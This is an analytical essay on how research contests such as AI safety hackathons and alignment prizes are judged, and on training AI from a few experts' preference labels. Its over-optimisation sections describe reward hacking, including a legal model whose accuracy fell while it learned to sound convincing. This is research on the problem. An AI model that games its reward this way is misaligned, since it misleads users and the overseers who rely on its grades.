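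*The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey et al., 2026) describes the plan for an April 2026 event. More than 40 judges would score entries on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity, and the organisers would check for dangerous information before publishing anything. The organisers expected over 100 teams but did not say how many judges would read each entry. If three judges read each entry, each judge would read seven or eight entries, only slightly more than the five or so needed before fully correcting scores for each judge's harshness starts to help.

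*Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* (2024) describes an earlier event with 23 final entries. Four outside judges and Apart's leadership picked four winners, who shared $2,000. Each winning project is shown with comments from two judges, and the pair varies by project. If the judges split up the scoring the same way, some teams may have drawn harsher judges than others. The account gives no scores, so a losing team can't tell how close it came.

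The only published evidence of how much Apart's judges agree comes from a small event in December 2022. Two judges ranked the 11 entries separately and, according to Apart Research, chose the same top four and the same honourable mention. Two random rankings would match this well about once in 2,300 tries. The agreement is impressive, but weekend projects can vary widely in quality, which makes the best ones easier to spot. One of the judges mentioned the match in reply to a reader's comment, and organisers may be less likely to volunteer a disagreement.

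Apart also reports that its events have led to 22 peer-reviewed papers. That suggests some of the work was good, but it is little evidence of how well the judges chose, because Apart invites top teams to a fellowship that helps them continue their work. A fair test would compare winners with teams that narrowly missed out and got the same help.

### Two alignment prizes

Judges can award a prize to entries that pass a test instead of ranking them. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* did this for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to answer honestly when it knows the answer. The centre had listed situations in which earlier training methods would fail. It offered $5,000 for any method that worked in all of them, and $50,000 for one that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

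The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. By the end of the contest in early 2022, the centre had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised the centre, though most explored approaches it had already considered.

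The test required more judgment than it seems to. Some proposals failed in a way that had the same structure as a listed failure but was technically different, and the centre found it unclear whether they deserved a prize. It admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. That difference matters because proposals had to clear a fixed bar.

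The AI Alignment Awards invited short proposals on two problems: AI systems that learn the wrong goal and AI systems that resist being shut down. In 2023 the organisers reported 118 submissions. Four people judged the first round, and three senior researchers judged the second. Seven entries won between $5,000 and $16,000, far below the advertised maximum of $100,000, which the organisers had reserved for exceptional work.

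In his published comments, the judge John Wentworth wrote that a proposal that won $11,000 "isn't particularly promising", but that its author had an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. Awarding the prize anyway makes sense if the aim is to find talented people, which was one of the organisers' stated aims. But if one judge scores the idea and another scores the author's potential, they can disagree widely without either being wrong, so organisers should tell judges which to score.

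Critics questioned the panel before the judging began. One machine learning researcher took a quick look at the publications of the four judges named at the launch and counted only one first-author paper at a leading conference. Another commenter associated two of the judges with the minority view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how less radical proposals would fare. The organisers replied that they had chosen people who had thought hard about these particular problems. That is a good reason, but it doesn't answer the concern about less radical proposals. Adding judges from the same circle would make the results more repeatable but leave any shared bias in place.

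Neither contest appears to have published individual judges' scores, or to have followed up its winners alongside the entries it rejected.

### Finding the best of thirty

Suppose one entry's shared value is d points higher than its rival's, and n judges score both. If E is the error variance of a single score, the chance that the better entry gets the higher average is

Φ(d / √(2E / n))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. The formula includes a 2 because both averages contain error. With the usual error variance of 4 and a gap of one point, it gives the earlier figures of 64 per cent for one judge, 73 for three and 89 for twelve. If each entry has its own three judges, differences in how harshly the judges score reduce the 73 per cent to 71.

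The top two entries in a contest are usually less than one point apart. Among thirty entries whose shared values have a standard deviation of 1, the best is on average 0.43 points better than the second best. Three judges would put two entries that far apart in the right order about 60 per cent of the time, and it would take about 70 judges to get the order right 90 per cent of the time.

The best entry also has to outscore the other 28, any of which might score well by luck. Numerical calculation shows that the entry with the highest average score is truly the best of the thirty about 27 per cent of the time with three judges, and about half the time with twelve. A random pick would be right 3 per cent of the time.

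The winner is still likely to be a good entry. With three judges, the winner's shared value averages 1.3 points above the mean, compared with 2.0 for the true best entry. A small panel can therefore reliably reward good work, but it can't reliably identify the best entry. This limitation matters most when first prize is much larger than second.

### Comparing entries two at a time

Some organisers use pairwise comparisons instead of scores. In *Designing a Better Judging System*, Athalye argues that scores work badly at large hackathons because each judge sees only a small share of the projects. At HackMIT, the average judge saw 5 per cent. Judges also have nothing to compare the first entry with, and their standards drift over the day.

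The usual way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entry a strength:

odds that A beats B = strength of A / strength of B

On a logarithmic scale, the odds depend only on the difference between the two strengths. Suppose judges compare four entries in three pairings, three times each:

| Pairing | Result | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 2–1 | 2 to 1 |
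| B against C | B wins 2–1 | 2 to 1 |
| C against D | C wins 2–1 | 2 to 1 |

Strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly. B and C both won three times out of six, but B is rated twice as strong because it faced stronger opponents. The model also predicts that A would beat D eight times out of nine, although no judge compared them.

With more tangled results, a computer starts from a guess and repeatedly updates each entry's strength:

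new strength = wins / sum of [comparisons with each opponent / (own strength + opponent's strength)]

For B, this gives 3 / (3/12 + 3/6) = 4, so B's strength no longer changes. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* presents a procedure that reaches the same answer faster, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more, though a contest with forty entries doesn't need it.

Three comparisons of a pair always produce a majority, so one entry in each pair would look stronger even if all four were equally good. An entry that wins every comparison would get an infinite strength. Athalye's first system avoided this by penalizing extreme strengths, which has the same effect as pulling averages toward the mean. The comparisons also have to link all the entries, directly or through other entries, just as shared entries have to link judges who give scores.

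The later system, now known as Gavel, also decides where judges go. Athalye, in *Implementing a Scalable Judging System*, describes how it worked at HackMIT:

1. A judge looks at one project, then goes to a second and votes for the better of the two.
2. The software updates its estimates of the projects' strengths.
3. It sends the judge to the project from which it expects to learn most, and the judge compares that with the previous one. A comparison with a nearly certain result teaches little, so close contests and projects with few votes tend to come first.

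In 90 minutes, 108 judges cast 1,351 votes on 195 projects. Each project got about seven or eight visits, and each visit took under seven minutes, including the walk between projects. A panel of five then made the hardest decision, choosing the winners from the top ten at its own discretion after hearing a five-minute pitch from each.

Junction's *Reviewing* describes a method in which participants judge one another's projects, on the grounds that hackers know best what makes a good hack. This provides plenty of judges, but many participants at an AI safety event are newcomers, and their shared opinion of what reduces risk may differ from that of experienced researchers.

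### When comparisons beat scores

A comparison of two entries shows which one a judge prefers but not by how much. If judges' errors follow a bell curve and the entries are close in quality, a comparison carries about 64 per cent as much information as the gap between the same judge's scores for the two. Comparisons are therefore better only if turning an impression into a score increases the error variance by more than about 57 per cent. That is plausible for a volunteer who sees a few entries out of hundreds, but less so for an expert who reads fifteen and can go back and adjust earlier scores.

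For forty entries, about 200 comparisons would separate the entries roughly as well as three scores per entry. That is five comparisons per entry, and Athalye's two events collected between six and seven. But a judge who compares each entry with the one they read before it makes only one comparison per reading, so 200 comparisons take a little over 200 readings, while scoring each entry three times takes 120.

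Scoring entries works better when there are few qualified judges and they can read many of the same entries, while comparing entries with each other suits large events where many judges each see a few projects.

Pairwise judging can still produce consistent rankings. In *Howzat?* (2024), experts chose the better of two hints for people learning to program, and the rankings for four sets of hints had reliabilities of 0.73, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.60. Each ranking combined all the judges' choices, so these figures are comparable to the reliability of a panel, not of a single judge.

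### Agreement in other contests

Evidence from ordinary hackathons is less encouraging. In *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (2025), two people with experience of organising and judging hackathons rated 30 projects. Their agreement on novelty was low (kappa 0.18) and fell on finer scales, and one of them agreed more with an AI model than with the other person. Agreement on usefulness was stronger. With 30 projects, the kappa for novelty is uncertain by about 0.35 either way, but it is not evidence that hackathon judges agree more than grant reviewers do.

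Research contests rarely test whether judges would give the same entry the same score twice. In 2008 Robert Hodgson reported such a test from a major American wine competition, where judges unknowingly tasted the same wine three times, poured from the same bottle. Only about one judge in ten kept all three scores within a single medal category, and another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Differences in taste or philosophy between judges cannot explain this, because the inconsistency was within each judge's own scores.

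A careful panel may also fail to predict which businesses will succeed. David McKenzie and Dario Sansone followed entrants to a business plan competition in Nigeria for three years and found that judges' scores did not correlate with survival, employment, sales or profits. Simple facts about the entrepreneurs, such as age and sector, predicted somewhat better, but nothing predicted these outcomes well. A start-up's success depends on customers and luck in ways that the value of a research report does not, so this result is only weak evidence about safety prizes.

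### A design for forty entries and eight judges

If all eight judges read all forty entries, they would do 320 readings. The following plan needs about 206, or 26 per judge, which takes a little over four hours at ten minutes per reading.

| Stage | Entries | Judges per entry | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared entries | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| All other entries | 36 | 3 | 108 |
| Finalists | 10 | 5 more | up to 50 |
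| Repeats | 2 per judge | 1 | 16 |

Before judging starts, someone who knows the dangers should remove entries that contain hazardous information. Judges should also declare any links to the teams and skip those entries. The organiser then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick four entries that look different in quality, and have all eight judges score them on a ten-point scale.
2. Give each of the other 36 entries to a different trio of judges, so that every judge reads 13 or 14 of them. Any two judges then have about eight entries in common, counting the shared four.
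3. Collect all the scores before anyone discusses them, estimate how harsh each judge is, and apply a shrunk correction.
4. Pull the averages toward the mean, since four entries have eight scores and the rest have three, and send the top ten to the final.
5. Have each finalist read by the judges who have not yet scored it, and rank the finalists on all eight scores.

With the usual variances, the truly best entry reaches the final about four times in five. Taking only eight finalists would save ten readings but lower this to about three in four. If two entries tie for the last place, the one with three scores should go through, because five more could change its position a great deal, while the other already has eight.

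Every judge has read all ten finalists by the end of the final, so the organiser can ask each judge to rank them. Each ranking gives 45 pairwise comparisons without any more reading. These comparisons aren't independent of the scores, but they help separate the finalists when a judge has given several of them an 8.

Eight scores per finalist are still too few to tell the closest ones apart. A finalist whose average is half a point above another's has a 66 per cent chance of being truly better. The chance is 79 per cent for a lead of one point and 95 per cent for two. The top two averages will typically be about half a point apart, so most contests run this way would have no clear winner.

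The organiser should decide in advance what counts as a tie. Treating every entry within half a point of the leader as joint first would usually produce about two winners, and a one-point rule would produce about four. The winners could split the combined prize money for the places they occupy. Open Philanthropy gave two equal first prizes of $50,000 in its AI Worldviews Contest. Sponsors may dislike having no single winner to announce, but the half-point rule seems a reasonable compromise.

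To measure consistency, each judge scores two entries from the first round again near the end, without seeing the earlier scores. Judges will recognise the projects, so this can't be as blind as the wine test, and remembering their earlier scores will make them look more consistent than they are. Waiting a week or two before the repeat would help. If both of a judge's scores for an entry count toward the result, the organiser should count their average as one score.

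Half the average squared difference between first and second scores estimates the variance caused by temporary factors such as tiredness. If this estimate is 2, then half of the error variance of 4 is temporary, and a clearer form or more time per entry might reduce it. The other half reflects lasting differences of opinion about particular entries. Sixteen repeats give only a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1.1 to 4.6, but an organiser who runs several events a year could pool the repeats.

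## Training AI on feedback from a few qualified people

The judges of a hackathon affect one event. When AI developers train a model on expert judgments, a few people can influence every answer the model gives afterwards. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, with the score as the logarithm of an answer's strength.
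3. Training adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

Developers can also skip the third step and use best-of-n sampling, which means keeping the highest-scoring of n answers the model writes.

Few people can say which of two alignment research plans is better, whether a long proof has a gap, or whether a reported security flaw is real. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean up preference data, mentions pairs of answers that people outside the field could not easily tell apart. Even data on everyday requests, which almost anyone can judge, can come from a small group. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 per cent of the data.

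### How often annotators agree

In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers picked the same text out of four about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38 to 46 per cent of the time.

Later projects mostly asked people to choose between two answers, where chance agreement is 50 per cent. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, reports 72.6 per cent agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3 per cent among a separate group. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers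 only about 63 per cent of the time.

Agreement of 72 per cent is a kappa of 0.44. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a single-rater reliability of about 0.64, well above the 0.2 common in grant review. When people score one answer at a time, reliability is closer to that of grant review. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had members of the public score AI answers from 1 to 100. Single-rater reliability for written answers was 0.24, and averages of about nine people reached 0.74. Differences in how harshly people score count as error in these figures, which explains part of the gap between 0.24 and 0.64.

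How much experts agree when they judge expert work depends heavily on the question. They agree closely when they check specific points, as two teaching assistants did with students' proofs in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) and two annotators did with AI-written research plans in *Idea2Plan* (2025). Experts in *PRBench* (2025) agreed less when they graded AI answers to professional problems, although they also had a rubric.

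Agreement is even lower on overall quality. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 16 experts to compare 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts on each pair. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) recruited 50 people with graduate training to compare ten pairs of reports by AI research systems.

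| Task | Agreement | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, marked with a rubric (three of five parts) | 93–100% | – | *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* |
| Research plans, yes-or-no questions | 88% | 0.77 | *Idea2Plan* |
| Professional problems, marked with a rubric | – | 0.59 | *PRBench* |
| Research reports, overall preference | 71% | 0.43 | Lv and colleagues |
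| Reports by AI research systems, overall preference | 58% | 0.16 | *The Alien Space of Science* |

Annotators agree more when they use a rubric, partly because the rubric's author has already made the hardest judgments. Two annotators can agree that a plan includes a proper comparison and still disagree about whether anyone should carry out the plan.

Lv and colleagues' model probably has much more room to improve than they suggest. They treat 71 per cent as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels, and conclude that their model, at 66 per cent, has closed most of the gap. But the model has to match the majority of three experts, which is less noisy than one expert's choice. If the differences between reports follow a bell curve, a model that knew the experts' shared preference exactly would match that majority about 85 per cent of the time.

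### Random errors and shared errors

Some disagreement arises because people do not always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. That rate would result if each choice independently had a one-in-five chance of going against the person's settled preference.

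Random errors like these mostly increase the amount of data needed. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, training a reward model takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many when one in five is wrong. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human annotators and added noise that reversed 33.6 per cent of its choices. The trained models kept improving with more data in the same pattern as without the noise, though Aouad and colleagues suspect that the pattern takes more data to emerge clearly when labels are noisy.

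With too few labels, random noise can still do lasting damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped labels in Anthropic's published preference data. Swapping 16 per cent of the labels for one model, or 33 per cent for another, halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. The smaller gap is partly appropriate, since a reward model should be less confident when its labels are less reliable. More worryingly, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. At that point the labels contained no information, so the model relied on length.

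More data does not remove an error that annotators share. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such an error does damage only when it favours some answers over others, since adding the same amount to every score is harmless. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for instance, seldom checked web links, so they often preferred answers with links that did not work.

Training then amplifies the preference. In theory, fully trained models follow this rule:

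new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(score difference / penalty)

The penalty sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which a shared bias moves annotators from choosing A half the time to choosing it 53 per cent of the time, a score difference of 0.12. With a penalty of 0.05, the value OpenAI used in most of its 2020 summarisation work, the odds of A rise elevenfold, so a model that used to give the two answers equally often would give A 92 per cent of the time.

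### When training goes too far

Training favors answers that the reward model scores highly, so it tends to select answers that the reward model overrates (the winner's curse). If the reward model's errors followed a bell curve and were unrelated to quality, the gains would be smaller than predicted, but the answers would never get worse. Answers get worse when the reward model gives an unusual kind of answer a high score it doesn't deserve.

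*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three answers. People would rate A, B and C at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model is partly swayed by a superficial feature and gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Suppose the original model gives A 50 per cent of the time, B 49 per cent and C only 1 per cent. The rule above then gives these results:

| Penalty | A | B | C | Average quality |
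|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.75 |
| 0.03 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.005 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

C is so rare at first that annotators would hardly ever see it. Gentle training helps because it mostly replaces B with A. With a weaker penalty, C's tiny advantage over A determines the outcome.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall. One large reward model played the part of the humans, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true quality followed

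gain = ax − bx²

where x measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and a and b depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at x = a / 2b and then falls, while the predicted score keeps rising. The labels in this experiment contained no noise at all, so careless annotators were not the cause. More data raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Those models were small by current standards, so the threshold may now be lower.

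*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an extreme case, a legal model trained on an imperfect reward. The model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points, while its answers grew by an average of 86 words, cited more sources and scored almost perfectly on a measure of sounding like a lawyer. Human judges could reward the same behaviour. Chris Cundy of the research organisation FAR.AI argued at a July 2026 workshop that wherever a judge can't fully check the work, convincing the judge is easier for a model than doing the job.

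In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises the limit by roughly 15 per cent. This suggests that a developer with few expert labels should stop training earlier. One practical way to find the stopping point, used in Anthropic's 2022 project, is to train two reward models on separate halves of the data, optimise against one and watch the other's scores. This exposes errors that come from having too little data, but not errors the annotators share, because both halves contain them.

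### Getting more out of each label

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each annotator's accuracy without an answer key:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the right answer for each item.
2. Estimate how often each annotator gives each answer when the current guess is right.
3. Work out the probability of each answer again, giving more weight to the votes of more accurate annotators.
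4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three annotators choose between two answers, and one is right 90 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent. A majority vote is right 79 per cent of the time, less often than the best annotator alone. Dawid and Skene's method estimates each annotator's accuracy from their answers, and with enough of them it would eventually give the best annotator's choice more weight than the other two combined.

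The method relies on annotators labelling many of the same items and making independent errors. If two annotators share a mistaken belief, their agreement will make them seem accurate, and the method will discount the one expert who recognises the mistake. Dropping weaker annotators is not a good substitute. OpenAI's summarisation team found that leaving out labellers with poor agreement did not help, and most attempts to filter the data made the reward model worse.

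Another approach gives each annotator a separate reward model but lets them share most of what they learn. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a reward model that first learns a common set of features from everyone's choices, which might turn out to represent things like rigour or brevity. Each person's score for an answer is then

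score = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

Only the weights differ between people, so a few choices are enough to fit the model to a new expert. A fully hierarchical version would also shrink each expert's weights toward the group's average. Barreto and colleagues found that the benefit over a single reward model grew with the number of raters and how much their preferences differed.

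Developers can also train several reward models and lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. Suppose three models give answer A scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and answer B scores of 1.0, 2.4 and 3.5. B has the higher average, 2.3 against 2.0. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 1.9 for A and about 1.05 for B, so training would favour A. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends this approach against over-optimisation. But all the reward models learn from the same annotators, so their scores will agree even where the annotators' feedback has taught them all the same mistake.

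Asking experts for new labels on the trained model's own answers does more to limit over-optimisation, because the experts then see the strange outputs the model has learned to produce. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated rounds of retraining slow over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) proposes a method for choosing which items to show experts when comparing models on a fixed budget. An AI judge first predicts which output experts would choose in each pair of model outputs. The method then sends each pair to an expert with a probability that is higher when the choice is hard to predict and lower when the label is expensive. Every pair has some minimum probability of being sent, so experts can still catch cases where the AI judge is confident but wrong.

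An expert's label is very useful for training when a pair is hard to predict because the AI judge lacks knowledge that experts have. Another label adds little if the pair is hard because the experts themselves are evenly split. Having two experts label a small sample of the uncertain pairs would show which explanation is more common.

### One rating on many items, or several on few

Suppose a developer can afford B ratings and collects k of them on each item. Let E be the error variance of one rating, and S the variance of real differences between items that the reward model's features don't capture. The average for each item then has a variance of S + E / k around the model's prediction. There are B / k items, so the uncertainty in what the model learns is proportional to

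(S + E / k) / (B / k) = (kS + E) / B

For a fixed number of ratings, the estimate's error variance is lowest when each item is rated only once (k = 1). A second rating of the same item averages out only rating error, while rating a new item also averages out differences between items. If the variance between items (S) is 1 and the variance of rating error (E) is 4, collecting three ratings per item increases the estimate's error variance by 40 per cent. This assumes that new items take no effort to produce, which is true of chatbot answers but not of research projects that take weeks.

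In 2020, OpenAI's summarisation team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons, even though taking the majority of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

Evaluation differs from training because models are scored against the labels. Suppose two reward models are right 85 and 80 per cent of the time. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong, the models will appear to be right 71 and 68 per cent of the time, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. If each test label is instead the majority of three such labels, the gap is four points. Labelling more items once each would also make the gap easier to detect, but only repeated ratings of the same items show how much of each model's apparent error comes from noise in the labels.

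An evaluation can need far more ratings than any expert panel could provide. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked for the best number of raters per item when testing whether two models differ. When it accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. The datasets cover toxic and unsafe conversation, on which people disagree a lot.

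Repeated ratings can also help a developer predict how much optimisation will achieve. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses a small set of such ratings to forecast the early part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. Its forecasts were more accurate than forecasts based only on the ratings' reliability. But the tests covered only optimisation weaker than picking the better of two answers, and in one real training experiment the gain was about half what the idealised calculation gives.

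A sensible compromise is to collect one rating for most items and several for a random tenth or so. OpenAI did something similar, drawing 10 to 20 per cent of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. Developers can then train the model on the items with one rating, and use the rest to measure noise in the ratings and test the model.

The number of raters matters separately from the number of ratings. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with a fixed group of raters, their limit on the reward model's error does not shrink below a certain level, however many items each person rates. Suppose each person's choices have a variance of 1 across items, and people's averages have a variance of 0.1. If five experts go from rating 100 items each to 1,000, the error variance falls by only 8 per cent. If the original 500 ratings came from twenty experts instead, it would fall by about two-thirds. In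 a field with few experts, recruiting a sixth expert may be worth more than paying the first five to rate more items, provided the sixth is qualified.

### When annotators want different things

The calculations so far have treated disagreement as error, but people can also disagree because their preferences differ. In an example from Barreto and colleagues, 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer the other. A model that always gives the majority's answer disappoints the 49 per cent.

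Training can produce this outcome from much smaller reward differences than developers might expect. Under the rule given earlier, with a penalty of 0.05, a 51–49 split in the labels becomes a 69–31 split in the model's answers. With a 60–40 split in the labels, the model gives the majority's answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Some common ways of cleaning data remove minority judgments even earlier. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), annotators agreed on 63 per cent of comparisons at first and about 85 per cent after discussion. The project discarded comparisons that remained unresolved, reasoning that each answer might have its own advantages. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but a model can then score well without handling the cases on which informed people disagree.

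Barreto and colleagues' solution is to learn each person's preferences and give different people different answers. This suits matters of taste, such as how long a summary should be, but not questions like whether a model should help with a potentially dangerous experiment, because a person who gets the permissive answer can harm everyone else. Developers have to choose one rule for such questions and, like a funder choosing judges, decide whose values count. They can at least record which annotator gave each label. Without that record, nobody can later distinguish five unsure experts from a panel in which three were certain of one answer and two of the other.

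### When the model is ahead of its graders

AI judges now often agree with experts as much as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 and with GPT-6 Astra's at 0.59. In *The Alien Space of Science*, an AI judge agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time, ten percentage points more than the experts agreed with one another.

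This doesn't show that the model judges research better than the experts do. If experts' scores correlate with each other at r, a model that predicted their consensus perfectly would correlate with each expert at √r, which is higher than r for any r between 0 and 1. For the idea scores, that limit is 0.75. For the comparisons of reports, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 67 per cent agreement, which the AI judge had already reached, though with only ten pairs the estimate is very uncertain. High agreement shows that a model is good at predicting what experts will say. If the experts share a mistake, a model that repeats it will score better than one that avoids it.

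An AI judge's agreement score also depends on what it is compared with. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared AI judges with the average of two experts, and warns that their agreement with this average can exceed the experts' agreement with each other simply because averaging removes noise. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) made a fairer comparison with crowdworkers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.58 against the average human score, while individual workers scored only 0.32 against the average of the others.

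*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) used a weaker test. It counted a model as expert-level if adding its answers to those of three experts did not significantly lower the group's agreement. The experts' own agreement on multiple-choice questions was 0.34, so a model could pass while making many mistakes. A model's disagreement with experts is more informative when the experts agree with each other for good reasons. On one part of the proof exercise, the two teaching assistants gave the same mark 93 per cent of the time, but the AI grader matched each of them only 33 per cent of the time.

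At the July workshop, Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio said that the latest models match or beat experts on many biology benchmarks because the answer keys record expert consensus, and models predict that consensus better than any one expert can. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that harder questions don't fix these benchmarks, since experts have no consensus at the edge of a field. SecureBio instead gives models the design of a real, unpublished experiment and checks their predictions against the result.

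Safety researchers could have both the model and a panel of experts predict the results of unpublished experiments, such as whether a monitoring method catches planted misbehaviour. That would show whether the model or the panel predicts what works more accurately, but not which problems are worth solving.
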